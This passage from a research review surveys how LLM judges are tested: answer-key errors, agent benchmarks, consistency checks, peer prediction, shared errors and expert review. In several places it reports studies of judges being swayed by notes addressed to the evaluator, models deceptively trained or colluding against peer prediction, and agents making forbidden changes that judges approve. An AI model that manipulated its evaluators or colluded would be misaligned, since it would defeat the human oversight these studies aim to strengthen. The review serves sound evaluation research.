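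The test format also affects how well a judge scores. When GPT-4o graded answers one at a time without a reference, its kappa was only 0.46, even on questions it could answer. In the paired test, it had the information that one of the two answers was better, which a judge often lacks in practice.

All of these judges are now old, and current models can answer many more questions. But a stronger judge still can't answer every question, and developers usually need the most help with hard ones. Subramanian's results suggest that a stronger model can supply the missing reference. He tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text. When GPT-5.6 supplied a reference answer, 11 of them reached 90–93% on JudgeBench. Kev-4B, the weakest without a reference, rose from 66.6% to 88.0%. GPT-5.6 had done most of the difficult work by answering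 the questions, so the verdicts could be only about as good as its answers.

### When the answer key is wrong

Researchers in these experiments use answer keys to mark the judge's verdicts, and sometimes also give them to the judge as references. If the key used for marking is wrong, a judge that gets the question right loses points. A wrong reference can also mislead the judge, and if researchers mark the verdict with the same key, they will count the judge's mistake as correct and won't notice the error.

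Such mistakes can be common. Krumdick and colleagues checked GPT-4's reference solutions to their 40 older questions and found 15 faulty. Some had the wrong final answer, and others reached the right one by invalid reasoning. Researchers had been using these references to grade mathematics and reasoning since 2023.

Small rates of label error matter more as judges improve. If 3% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores 97%, and a judge that scores 95% may have almost no room to improve its score. Reviewing disputed labels can help show whether the judge or the label is wrong. Li and colleagues conducted a blinded review of 69 disputed JudgeBench items for GPT-6 Astra and Jev, a much cheaper decision model. People sided with GPT-6 on 57 items and with Jev on one, so Jev seems to have been wrong in most of the disputes. Reviewing only disputed items is efficient, but it misses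 errors shared by the label and both judges.

#### Keys that leave out correct answers

An answer key can also be correct but incomplete. If a question asks who invented the telephone and the key lists only "Alexander Graham Bell", a grader may reject "A. G. Bell" or a defensible case for someone else. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that relied on reference answers wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. A match with the key was therefore strong evidence that an answer was right, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence of an error.

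In the same study, 26 answers were wrong according to the answer key, but human annotators found them factually correct. Judges that saw only the key gave these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34, while judges that saw retrieved facts instead of the key gave them between 0.65 and 0.78.

Reference answers do the most harm when a task has many acceptable answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares judges on two tasks using balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on correct and on faulty items, where guessing gives 0.50. On short factual questions, judges scored 0.92 with a reference answer and 0.65 with no evidence. When they looked for errors in summaries of an article, they scored 0.57 with no evidence, 0.55 with a reference summary and 0.77 with the article. Judges treated facts missing from the reference summary as errors, even though a good summary can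 include them.

#### Judges that overrule the key

A judge may also ignore the reference answer it is given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with different answers and told judges to grade by them. The judges often failed to follow the new reference when it contradicted what they had learned in training. These failures almost disappeared when the replacement matched what the judge had learned, so the judges were evidently able to follow the procedure.

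Departing from a reference answer helps only when that answer is wrong. Krumdick and colleagues found that some judges recognised a false reference and graded the answer correctly, but judges that departed from a false reference had more often reasoned badly. Even a correct reference can make judges less accurate. In *AgentJudgeBench*, which tests judges on agents' use of software tools, showing the correct answer lowered accuracy by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers suggest that these judges relied on it too heavily.

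### Agents and the records they leave

When an agent books flights or edits code, it changes something outside the conversation, and researchers can inspect the result. In tau2-bench, an agent handles requests from a simulated customer under a written company policy, and the benchmark compares the final database with the correct one. Some requests break the policy, so the agent should refuse them and leave the database unchanged.

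*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested whether an LLM judge that reads the conversation can replace this check. Two agents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, handled 90 airline and retail tasks repeatedly, for 2,160 episodes in total. The main judge, also GPT-4.1 mini, saw the messages and the agent's actions but not the correct result.

The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when Im asked it twice, but it matched the database check on only 56.2% of episodes. It was consistent largely because it approved nearly everything. It approved 929 of the 1,007 episodes that failed the database check, and rejected only 17 of those that passed. Approving every episode would have matched the check 53.4% of the time, and the judge's kappa against the check works out to about 0.07.

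The database check is not perfect either. Im and a colleague labelled whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 120 episodes, without seeing any automatic verdicts. Weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes, their labels matched the database check on 82%. The judge matched their labels on 58%.

In 11 of the labelled episodes, the agent changed the database when it should have refused. In one, it cancelled a reservation against policy, but the conversation was polite and ended smoothly. The table shows how different evaluators handled these 11 episodes and the 55 in which the agent did everything right. The judges could read the full conversation.

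| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Database check | 0 | 9 |

The stronger judge did better, but giving it the policy made it reject most of the good work along with the bad. A judge's strictness can evidently vary greatly with its instructions, and the 98.2% consistency figure does not show this.

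The simple rule uses no language model and checks only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one occurred. Its perfect record on forbidden changes was guaranteed, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task did not call for one, and the rule flags every such change. A harder test is the 53 episodes in which the annotators thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. The rule caught 24 of these, the database check 40, and GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy 34. In most of the episodes the rule missed, the customer was entitled to the change, but the agent made it incorrectly or at the wrong time.

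Im's two annotators worked for the same organisation and often disagreed about whether an agent had followed the policy (kappa 0.31 after they clarified the criterion). None of the main evaluators did better than assuming the agent always complied. A database records what changed, but not everything the agent should have done along the way.

#### Incomplete tests

Tests of computer programs have a similar problem. They can miss a mistake that nobody wrote a test for, or reject a correct program because they require an unnecessary detail. Wen and colleagues' training reward was an extreme case, because it gave full marks for passing two easy tests. Even thorough tests cover only part of what programmers want. METR found that maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests.

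This makes it hard to interpret a result from *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026). Three judges reviewed coding agents' attempts to fix 250 real software problems, and Li compared their verdicts with the projects' tests. The judges accepted failed fixes more often when the agent was more capable. In a follow-up with eight agents, the rank correlation between capability and false acceptance was 0.94.

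One explanation is that better agents make subtler mistakes. Another is that the tests are too narrow and reject more of their acceptable fixes. Li treats the tests as a reference standard, not as the truth, and no independent human reviewer had yet checked the fixes. Until someone does, the result is good evidence that judges and tests disagree more for stronger agents, but weaker evidence about which is wrong.

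Li also compared two customer-service agents on an earlier version of tau2-bench. One agent scored nine points higher on the database check, but one of the judges ranked it lower because of a procedural habit that the check doesn't measure. Whether that judge made a mistake depends on whether the habit matters to the company, which can't be determined from the database.

### Machine-checked proofs

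Tests sample a program's behaviour, whereas a proof checker examines every step of an argument. The checker takes a theorem and its proof, written in a formal language such as Lean, and accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules. Nobody has to understand the proof to know it is valid, so a checker can verify work too long or too specialised for any available referee.

This makes proof checking an attractive source of labels for testing judges, but studies of judges that read ordinary mathematical writing have relied on human marks. Gonzalez and colleagues used mathematicians' grades in *QEDBENCH*. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* reports that the inexpensive GPT-OSS-120B matched human graders' pass-or-fail marks about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 did, at about a hundredth of the cost. Either the cheap judge was equally good, or errors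 in the human marks hid some of Opus's advantage. Opus followed the graders' finer-grained scores more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.72 compared with 0.62–0.68 for the cheap judges.

A checker could not replace those graders on its own, because it can't read an ordinary written proof. A person or a model has to translate the proof into a formal language first. A failed translation doesn't show that the original is wrong, and a successful one doesn't show that it is right, because the translator may have repaired a gap.

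A proof checker could be more useful for producing arguments that are certainly wrong. Researchers could take plausible statements that checked proofs have shown to be false and ask models to prove them. Every resulting "proof" would contain an error, even if no expert could find it. The share that a judge accepted would be its false positive rate on those arguments. This test would require no human grading, but it would not show how often the judge rejected valid proofs.

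#### Proving the wrong statement

A checker guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement means what its author intended. Some mismatches come from technical conventions. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers never gives a negative result, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and the standard library defines division by zero as zero. If an author overlooks these conventions, the formal theorem can be easier to prove than the intended one, or different from it.

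Contradictory assumptions are another danger. A checker will accept a proof that every whole number greater than 5 and less than 3 is prime, because no such number exists. In a long theorem with dozens of assumptions, a contradiction may be much harder to see.

People therefore still have to read the statement and the definitions it depends on. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, and the work doesn't grow with the length of the proof. But it requires someone who understands the question, and if a judge misread the question in the same way the translator did, it would appear correct.

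### Forecasts that events resolve

Future events can supply answers that nobody knows when a judge gives its verdict. Forecasting contests already score forecasters against such events, but scoring judges this way is better regarded as a proposal. A judge would compare two forecasts and the arguments for them, and researchers would wait to see which forecast was more accurate.

A common measure of a forecast's error is the Brier score. For an event that either happens or doesn't, it is

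$$B = (f - o)^2$$

where $f$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

A single outcome is a poor test of a judge's verdict. Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance that a bill will pass, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 95%. If the bill passes, the first forecast has a squared error of 0.09 and the second 0.0025, so the overconfident forecast looks better. Since this happens 70% of the time, a perfect judge that always chose the 70% forecast would pick the one with the lower error on only 30% of such questions.

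The better forecaster wins on average because the overconfident one suffers a much larger penalty when the bill fails. The expected scores are 0.21 for the 70% forecast and about 0.27 for the other. Researchers should therefore score the judge by the average Brier score of the forecasts it chooses, instead of by how often it picks the winner. The expected difference would reach twice its standard error after about 54 independent questions like this one, or more if the two forecasts were closer together. Fifty questions about the same election would provide much less evidence than 50 unrelated ones.

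The judge must also give its verdict before the answer is known, or at least without access to later information, so researchers may wait months for a result. Some important advice can never be checked against an outcome. If a government rejects a policy because a model predicted that it would fail, nobody learns whether the prediction was right. Questions also need precise wording, since a dispute over whether a "ceasefire" has occurred causes the same problem as an ambiguous answer key.

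### From checkable tasks to the rest

Developers mostly want judges for work that has no answer key. A high score on JudgeBench helps them only if the ability it measures carries over to that work.

Some evidence suggests that judging depends on a fairly general ability. In *RankJudge*, the ranking of judges stayed much the same across subjects. Subramanian found that decision models' scores on general leaderboards, which contained no judging tasks, correlated at about 0.95 with their accuracy as judges. But the best judge on an easy task may also be the best on a hard one and still be wrong half the time, so a stable ranking doesn't imply stable accuracy. These comparisons also use only tasks with known answers, so they can't show how judges perform on tasks that have none.

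Accuracy varies greatly between checkable tasks. Li and colleagues found Jev within about three points of GPT-6 when the text itself was enough to reach a verdict, as when a judge compares an answer with the supplied evidence. Jev trailed by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, programming, mathematics and logic puzzles. On longer prose with no reference, every language model they tested was close to chance and still confident. In *AgentJudgeBench*, judges' accuracy fell as tasks became harder, and it fell 1.5 times as fast when they did not have the correct answer. On the hardest tasks, all six judges scored between 77% and 82%, regardless of size.

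Krumdick and colleagues' results give reason to expect LLM judges to do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked. The judges they tested were unreliable on questions the judges could not answer themselves, and the researchers could identify those questions only because experts had written solutions. Without solutions, a developer can't tell which verdicts are on questions the judge can't answer. Judges may also be most likely to fail on tasks that human experts can't do, although a model could do well on some of them.

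Known answers can at least show whether a judge behaves more like Christiano and colleagues' "direct translator" or their "human simulator". This requires cases that would fool people but in which a proof, a hidden test or a later event reveals the truth. JudgeBench does not record human judgments of its pairs, but researchers could add human votes and report the judge's accuracy separately for the pairs that most people got wrong.

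Benchmark answers rarely contain attempts to manipulate the judge, but a model in training may learn to manipulate it if the judge's approval earns a reward. Researchers can also use known answers to measure how easily a judge is manipulated. Subramanian took pairs of answers from JudgeBench and LLMBar and added a note addressed to the evaluator to the wrong answer in each pair. The note reversed 4.7% of pplx-decider's correct verdicts and 49.0% of Mercury-Decide's, although the two decision models had similar JudgeBench scores (81.1% and 79.7%). It reversed 0.4% of Claude Opus 5.5's correct verdicts. The note was crude, and a more persuasive one might still sway a judge that resisted it.

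Researchers can test transfer more directly by choosing a judge on easy questions and then measuring it on much harder ones whose answers they have kept back. This shows how quickly the judge's accuracy falls as questions get harder, up to the hardest questions with known answers. Beyond those, researchers need tests that work without labels, which benchmarks with known answers can help to check. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), for example, compares a label-free test called SAGE with labelled benchmarks.

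## Testing judges without labels: consistency and agreement among models

If a judge prefers one answer to another but reverses its verdict when the two swap places, at least one of its verdicts is wrong. Researchers can find such contradictions without human labels or an answer key, so they can use this test even on tasks that no person can evaluate.

### How SAGE counts contradictions

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* by Feng, Wang and colleagues introduces SAGE, a benchmark that tests judges without labels. It has 650 questions, each with six answers that form 15 pairs. The judge compares every pair in both orders and can declare a tie, giving 30 verdicts per question. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are closer in quality.

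SAGE has two measures. The first, the reversal rate, is the share of pairs for which the judge's verdict changes when the order of the pair is swapped, including pairs where it picks a winner in one order and declares a tie in the other. The second is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed.

A judge can contradict itself without any reversals. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, whichever answer comes first. No ranking fits these six verdicts, because if A is above B and B is above C, then A must be above C. Getting the ranking A, B, C takes two changes, because the verdict on A and C has to change in both orders. Changing it in only one order would create a reversal.

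If the correct verdicts form a ranking, the judge must therefore have made at least two errors. If the correct order is C, B, A, it made four errors out of six, because it was right about A and C but wrong about the other two pairs.

A judge that never contradicts itself can still be wrong. If the correct order of three answers was A, B, C, a judge that ranked them C, B, A would get every pair wrong and still get a perfect score for consistency. A judge that always chose the longer answer, or one that called every pair a tie, would also get a perfect score.

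SAGE can also penalise a judge for declaring a tie when it can't detect a difference. Such a judge might rate A and B as tied, and B and C as tied, but correctly rate A above C, and no ranking fits all three verdicts.

#### Results for models and people

Feng and colleagues tested 13 models and a group of people. The table shows four of the models.

| Judge | Reversal rate, easy | Reversal rate, hard | Changes needed, hard (of 30) |
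|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 33.1% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 8.9 |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% | 6.5 |

According to the paper's abstract, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. The results match that figure for Gemini, but GPT-5-Chat, the only version of GPT-5 included, reversed itself on 43.6% of hard pairs. Seven of the 13 models reversed themselves less often. A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would reverse itself on 50%.

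Some of these reversals matter little in practice. If two answers are almost equally good, a developer loses almost nothing by choosing either one, but SAGE counts the reversal in full.

The second measure adds little information about the models because every reversed pair produces at least one change. GPT-5-Chat's reversals account for about 6.5 of its 6.7 changes.

The human figures come from 20 graduate students who judged 50 sampled questions. Different students judged the two orders, so nobody could repeat a verdict from memory. The 33.2% therefore includes disagreement between people, whereas each model was compared only with itself. A student who judged both orders might well have been more consistent. Feng and colleagues treat the result as evidence that human labels are an unreliable gold standard, but careful people with different tastes could produce the same figure.

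Even so, on hard pairs, ten of the 13 models contradicted themselves more often than two different people contradicted each other. Seven of the 13 also needed more changes than people did.

#### Whether consistency predicts accuracy

To see whether inconsistent judges are also inaccurate, the researchers compared SAGE with two labelled benchmarks. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, in which the worse answer is superficially attractive, models' error rates had a rank correlation of 0.80 with their reversal rates and 0.79 with the number of changes they needed. On RewardBench 2, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.88.

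These correlations are high, but with only 13 models, a result of 0.79 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.9. The RewardBench 2 comparison also used 599 of SAGE's own questions, so it doesn't show how well SAGE predicts accuracy on other material.

The correlations may exist only because more capable models are better at both. In that case, SAGE would help a developer tell a strong model from a weak one, but would be less useful for choosing between two of similar ability. It could also mislead a developer who tried to improve a judge's score. When the researchers had judges write one set of criteria for each question and apply it to every pair, the reversal rate fell by 16.1%, but a judge that wrote bad criteria and applied them consistently would also have reversed itself less often.

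A judge can also be consistent by one measure and inconsistent by another. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest reversal rate, but when it scored the hard answers one at a time, its scores matched its own pairwise preferences for only 32.5% of pairs. The figure for GPT-5-Chat was 41.5%. Ties between scores may explain some of the mismatches.

Repeating the same verdict is an even weaker sign of accuracy. Im's tau2-bench judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time while approving most of the failed episodes. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found a similar gap in a small study of two older judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The judges scored 300 answers three times each and gave the same score all three times for 97.3% and 92.3% of the answers, respectively. But their scores correlated with the average of nine human raters at only 0.28 and 0.34. Disagreement among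 the raters can't explain these low correlations, because the raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.97.

### Finding errors in systems that outperform people

A chess program can play better than any person, so nobody can reliably check its assessment of a position. But a beginner can see that rotating a board without pawns doesn't change who is winning. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested models against rules of this kind. Each rule specifies how the correct answers to related questions must relate to each other. A model that breaks a rule has made at least one mistake, even if nobody can tell which answer is wrong.

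The chess program Leela Chess Zero rated 200,000 positions without pawns, along with rotated and mirrored versions, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but once Black had made that move, it put the chance at 0%.

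Serious contradictions were rare, but the researchers found up to nine times as many when they searched for positions likely to cause them instead of sampling at random. A judge that passes a random check may therefore still fail under a targeted search. A model rewarded during training for the judge's approval would in effect carry out such a search.

Leela plays at a superhuman level despite these mistakes, so a contradiction proves that a system has made an error, but not that a person would have done better.

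Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to forecast events. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but in 10.9% of cases the total was off by more than 20 points. That figure fell to 2.9% when the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. But with the same instruction, GPT-4 became less consistent across different wordings of a question, and serious failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Fixing one kind of contradiction may therefore not reduce others, and developers can test only the rules they have thought of.

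In a third experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and the researchers then changed the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases, the model denied bail at first but granted it when the record was worse.

The same idea would work for an LLM judge. If a researcher inserts a false statement into an answer, the judge's score for accuracy should not rise. This test would catch a judge that simply rewards length, which SAGE would not. The researcher needs to know only that the inserted statement is false, not how good the original answer was.

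### Rewarding reports that predict other reports

Contradictions can show that a judge is wrong, but never that it is right. Peer prediction is more ambitious. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005 as a way to reward honest reports that nobody can verify. It scores a report by how much it helps to predict someone else's report on the same thing:

$$S = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)}$$

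Here $x$ is the report being scored and $y$ is the other person's report. The score is positive if $x$ makes $y$ more likely and negative if $x$ makes $y$ less likely.

Suppose half the proofs in a set are valid, and two reviewers each judge validity correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. If both report honestly, they agree on 68% of proofs. So when the first reviewer says "valid", the chance that the second will say "valid" rises from 50% to 68%. The table shows the first reviewer's average score, using natural logarithms, if the second reviewer is honest.

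| First reviewer's strategy | Agreement with the second | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 68% | +0.07 |
| Always say "valid" | 50% | −0.07 |
| Report the opposite | 32% | −0.21 |

Reviewers score highest by reporting honestly, even though nobody has checked a proof. The method also gives little credit for agreement that was likely anyway. If 95% of the proofs were valid, a reviewer who always said "valid" would agree with the other reviewer 77% of the time but score about zero.

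The method does not ensure that the reviewers are judging the right thing. Suppose half of the proofs are neatly written, and both reviewers report neatness instead of validity. If each recognises neatness 95% of the time, they agree on 90.5% of proofs, even if neatness has nothing to do with validity. Once the scoring system has learned this pattern, their average score is 0.38, more than five times their score for judging validity.

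#### Scoring written reviews

Scoring a written report requires the probability of the entire text, which nobody can calculate by hand. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) proposes estimating it with a language model. The method works in theory only if the model's estimates are close to the true probabilities, which the paper acknowledges is a strong assumption.

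*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to academic peer reviews. A review is a judgement of a paper, so the same test can be used on an LLM judge that writes critiques. GPT-4o first rewrites the reviews in a uniform style. Then a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, estimates how much more likely one review becomes given another. In the most successful version, the smaller model is given the paper's abstract both with and without the other review, so repeating the abstract adds little to a review's score.

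The researchers compared the scores with an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews. The rank correlation was 0.48, slightly lower than the 0.54 for GPT-4o as an ordinary LLM judge.

GPT-4o was also easier to fool than peer prediction. The researchers replaced real reviews of 300 conference papers with ones Claude had written after reading only the abstracts. GPT-4o's scores rose by 0.72 standard deviations, while the peer prediction scores fell by 0.57. Padding reviews with meaningless sentences also raised GPT-4o's scores but not the peer prediction scores.

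Xu and colleagues assume that two reviews of the same paper are independent once the paper is taken into account. This assumption is more plausible for two people than for two language models with similar training. The researchers warn that if all the reference reviews came from GPT-4o, their method might unfairly give GPT-4o the highest score.

#### Training with peer prediction

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used peer prediction in place of a judge during training. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers that helped a 135-million-parameter model predict the answers of other models. This restored most of the accuracy lost to the deceptive training, and worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter LLM judge.

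The method often worked best when the predicting model was weak. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak model can't solve the problem, so it relies on the answer it reads, and a misleading answer hurts its predictions more. With a predictor of 0.5 billion parameters, scores correlated at 0.19 with the correctness of individual answers. With one of 7 billion, the correlation was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score higher.

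The correlation between average score and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The researchers suggest choosing the predictor by testing it on questions with known answers. This still requires labels, and the chosen predictor may not suit the unlabeled questions.

Under the basic theorem, if everyone starts with the same background beliefs, no participant gains by lying while the others are honest. A second theorem gives an approximate version of this result for large groups whose beliefs vary. Neither theorem covers collusion. In one experiment with four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half of the participants were deceptive, although honest answers did better with a smaller predictor.

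Even where the theorems apply, the method rewards models for reporting their judgments truthfully, so if they have all learned the same mistake, their reports will support it.

### Agreement among models

Developers often use a simpler method: they trust a verdict if several models agree on it. Agreement is weaker evidence the more errors the models share. If two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and err independently, they are right on 99% of the questions on which they agree. If they make half of their mistakes on the same questions, the figure falls to 94%.

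*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures this overlap with CAPA, a metric that resembles Cohen's kappa. CAPA compares two models' rate of agreement to the rate expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. When both models are wrong, they count as agreeing only if they choose the same wrong answer.

Nine judges graded other models' answers to MMLU-Pro questions without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Choosing a judge from a different developer doesn't remove this bias if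 the judge and the model it grades still make similar mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They compared 130 models, pairing only those from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern. Both studies use models from early 2025 or before, and neither shows why the errors converge. If the trend has continued, agreement among today's best models is weaker evidence that they are right than their accuracy alone would suggest.

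#### Majority votes

Shared errors also limit panels of judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such failure. The judges were therefore all wrong on 15% of these 341 items. About half of the verdicts on the 51 items were "contradiction", the correct label for only 16.5% of items overall.

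On a test of Colombian law, models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select the correct answer. Without an answer key, though, nobody could have identified the best model, so a vote may still be safer than picking one model at random.

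#### Consensus among judges and consensus among people

Models can also agree with each other about qualities on which people disagree. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five LLM judges with people on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. Three people rated every answer. The table shows the average correlation between two people and between two LLM judges.

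| Quality rated | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On linguistic acceptability, the judges agreed with each other as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% as high. Someone who saw only the agreement among the judges could easily conclude that they were as good as human raters. On task quality, which covers requirements that a rater can verify, the judges' agreement with people reached 88% of the human level.

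Adding more judges can't remove the errors they share. If further judges resembled these five, the average of an unlimited number would correlate with a person at

$$\frac{r_{JH}}{\sqrt{r_{JJ}}}$$

where $r_{JH}$ is the correlation between a judge and a person, and $r_{JJ}$ is the correlation between two judges. For linguistic acceptability this gives 0.35, so an unlimited panel of judges would predict a person's rating about as well as one other person does. For task quality it gives 0.57, well above the 0.47 between two people.

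The result for linguistic acceptability is a real failure, because speakers of a language determine what sounds natural in it. The result for hallucinations is harder to interpret. Mukherjee and colleagues class hallucination as a subjective quality, but whether an answer contains invented facts is largely a factual question. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most factual errors, so some of the disagreement may come from errors that the judges noticed and the raters did not.

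#### Contradictions that two models share

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, combined agreement with consistency. They gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake, and counting these cases requires no answer key.

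In their example, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. In six of those pairs, they also accept the true claim, so the contradiction is visible. In the other four, they reject the true claim, so their verdicts look exactly like agreement on the right answer. The researchers prove that, without further assumptions, no method can establish from unlabelled verdicts that the models share more than the six visible errors.

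The study covered 15 open-weight models. On three of its datasets, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair of models both accepted was false, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes. Shared contradictions alone would have revealed between 2% and 11%. The method reveals least about models trained to be consistent, because their mistakes rarely produce contradictions.

Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether pairing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, helps. They used simple classifiers that extract a model's verdict from its internal activations. Two models' errors were less correlated across families (0.26) than within a family (0.36), but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

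A short calculation shows why the benefit is so small. If two models each accepted 20% of false claims and their errors were independent, 4% of false claims would get past both. That share would be 9.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.36, and 8.2% if the correlation were 0.26. Halving each model's error rate while the correlation stayed at 0.36 would cut the share from 9.8% to 4.2%. A developer choosing a second judge should therefore usually care more about its accuracy than about who built it, although measuring accuracy requires labels.

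Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement, because when two models give opposite verdicts on a claim, one must be wrong. In this study, the less accurate classifier rejected about two fifths of the false claims that the more accurate one accepted. A developer who sent every disagreement to an expert could catch those errors but would miss the other three fifths, which both classifiers accepted.

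## Better human judgement as the reference: experts, criteria, critiques and debate

A developer who sends disputed verdicts to an expert trusts the expert to be right. Many researchers accept that human labels are often poor but want to improve them rather than abandon them. In their view, people judge badly when they have too little time, vague instructions or no help, and an LLM judge that agrees with well-supported people has passed a meaningful test. The agreement formula gives this view some support, because if errors are independent, raising label accuracy from 60% to 90% makes the test four times as sensitive to differences between judges.

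### Written criteria and a second look

Experts can support human judgement by deciding in advance what a good answer contains. For OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for grading replies in 5,000 conversations about health. A criterion might require the reply to tell the user to call an ambulance, and criteria for harmful content carry negative points. GPT-4.1 checks a reply against each criterion and adds up the points.

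To test this grader, the researchers used 34 criteria that several physicians had agreed were important. Physicians marked whether replies met them, and the researchers compared GPT-4.1's marks with the physicians', and each physician's marks with the other physicians'. GPT-4.1 did better than the average physician in five of seven areas. The test still measures agreement, but on much narrower questions than which of two replies is better, such as whether a reply mentions an ambulance. It does not show whether the criteria themselves are right.

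Another way is to have experts check finished annotations. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, had professional translators revise error marks on news translations. The original marks came from the translator doing the revision, another translator or an automatic system, and the translators did not know which. The table shows what they did with the English-to-German translations, as a percentage of the original number of marks.

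| Source of the first marks | Deleted | Changed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same translator | 10% | 6% | 41% |
| Another translator | 21% | 12% | 55% |
| Automatic system | 25% | 28% | 202% |

Translators found many errors they had missed the first time, even in their own work. The last figure is so high partly because the automatic systems had marked far fewer errors than people had.

Riley and colleagues had no correct answers to compare against, so they measured quality by how often separate groups of translators agreed. Before revision, two translators agreed 57% of the time on how two German translations compared. After both had revised either their own marks or another translator's, agreement rose to about 65%. For Chinese to English, it rose from about 53% to 57%. The groups had no members in common, so they did not agree merely because one had seen the other's marks, though both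 groups could still have made the same mistakes.

The researchers also planted false error marks in one document for each language pair. Translators left 13% of these marks unchanged in Chinese-to-English and 25% in English-to-German, and one translator left 79% unchanged.

### Sandwiching

The planted marks were useful because the researchers knew they were wrong and the translators did not. Experiments on assisted judgement also rely on researchers having answers that the participants lack, often in a setup called "sandwiching", where the model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another. For example, people without medical training might use a chatbot to answer medical questions, with doctors' answers serving as the key. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a 2021 proposal by Cotra,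 which Bowman and colleagues formalised in 2022.

Many experiments replace the stronger group with known answers, and some replace the weaker group with a weaker model. In every version, the experimenters know the right answer and the evaluators do not, so the experimenters can measure whether the help makes evaluators more accurate, not only whether it makes them agree with each other.

### Critiques written by models

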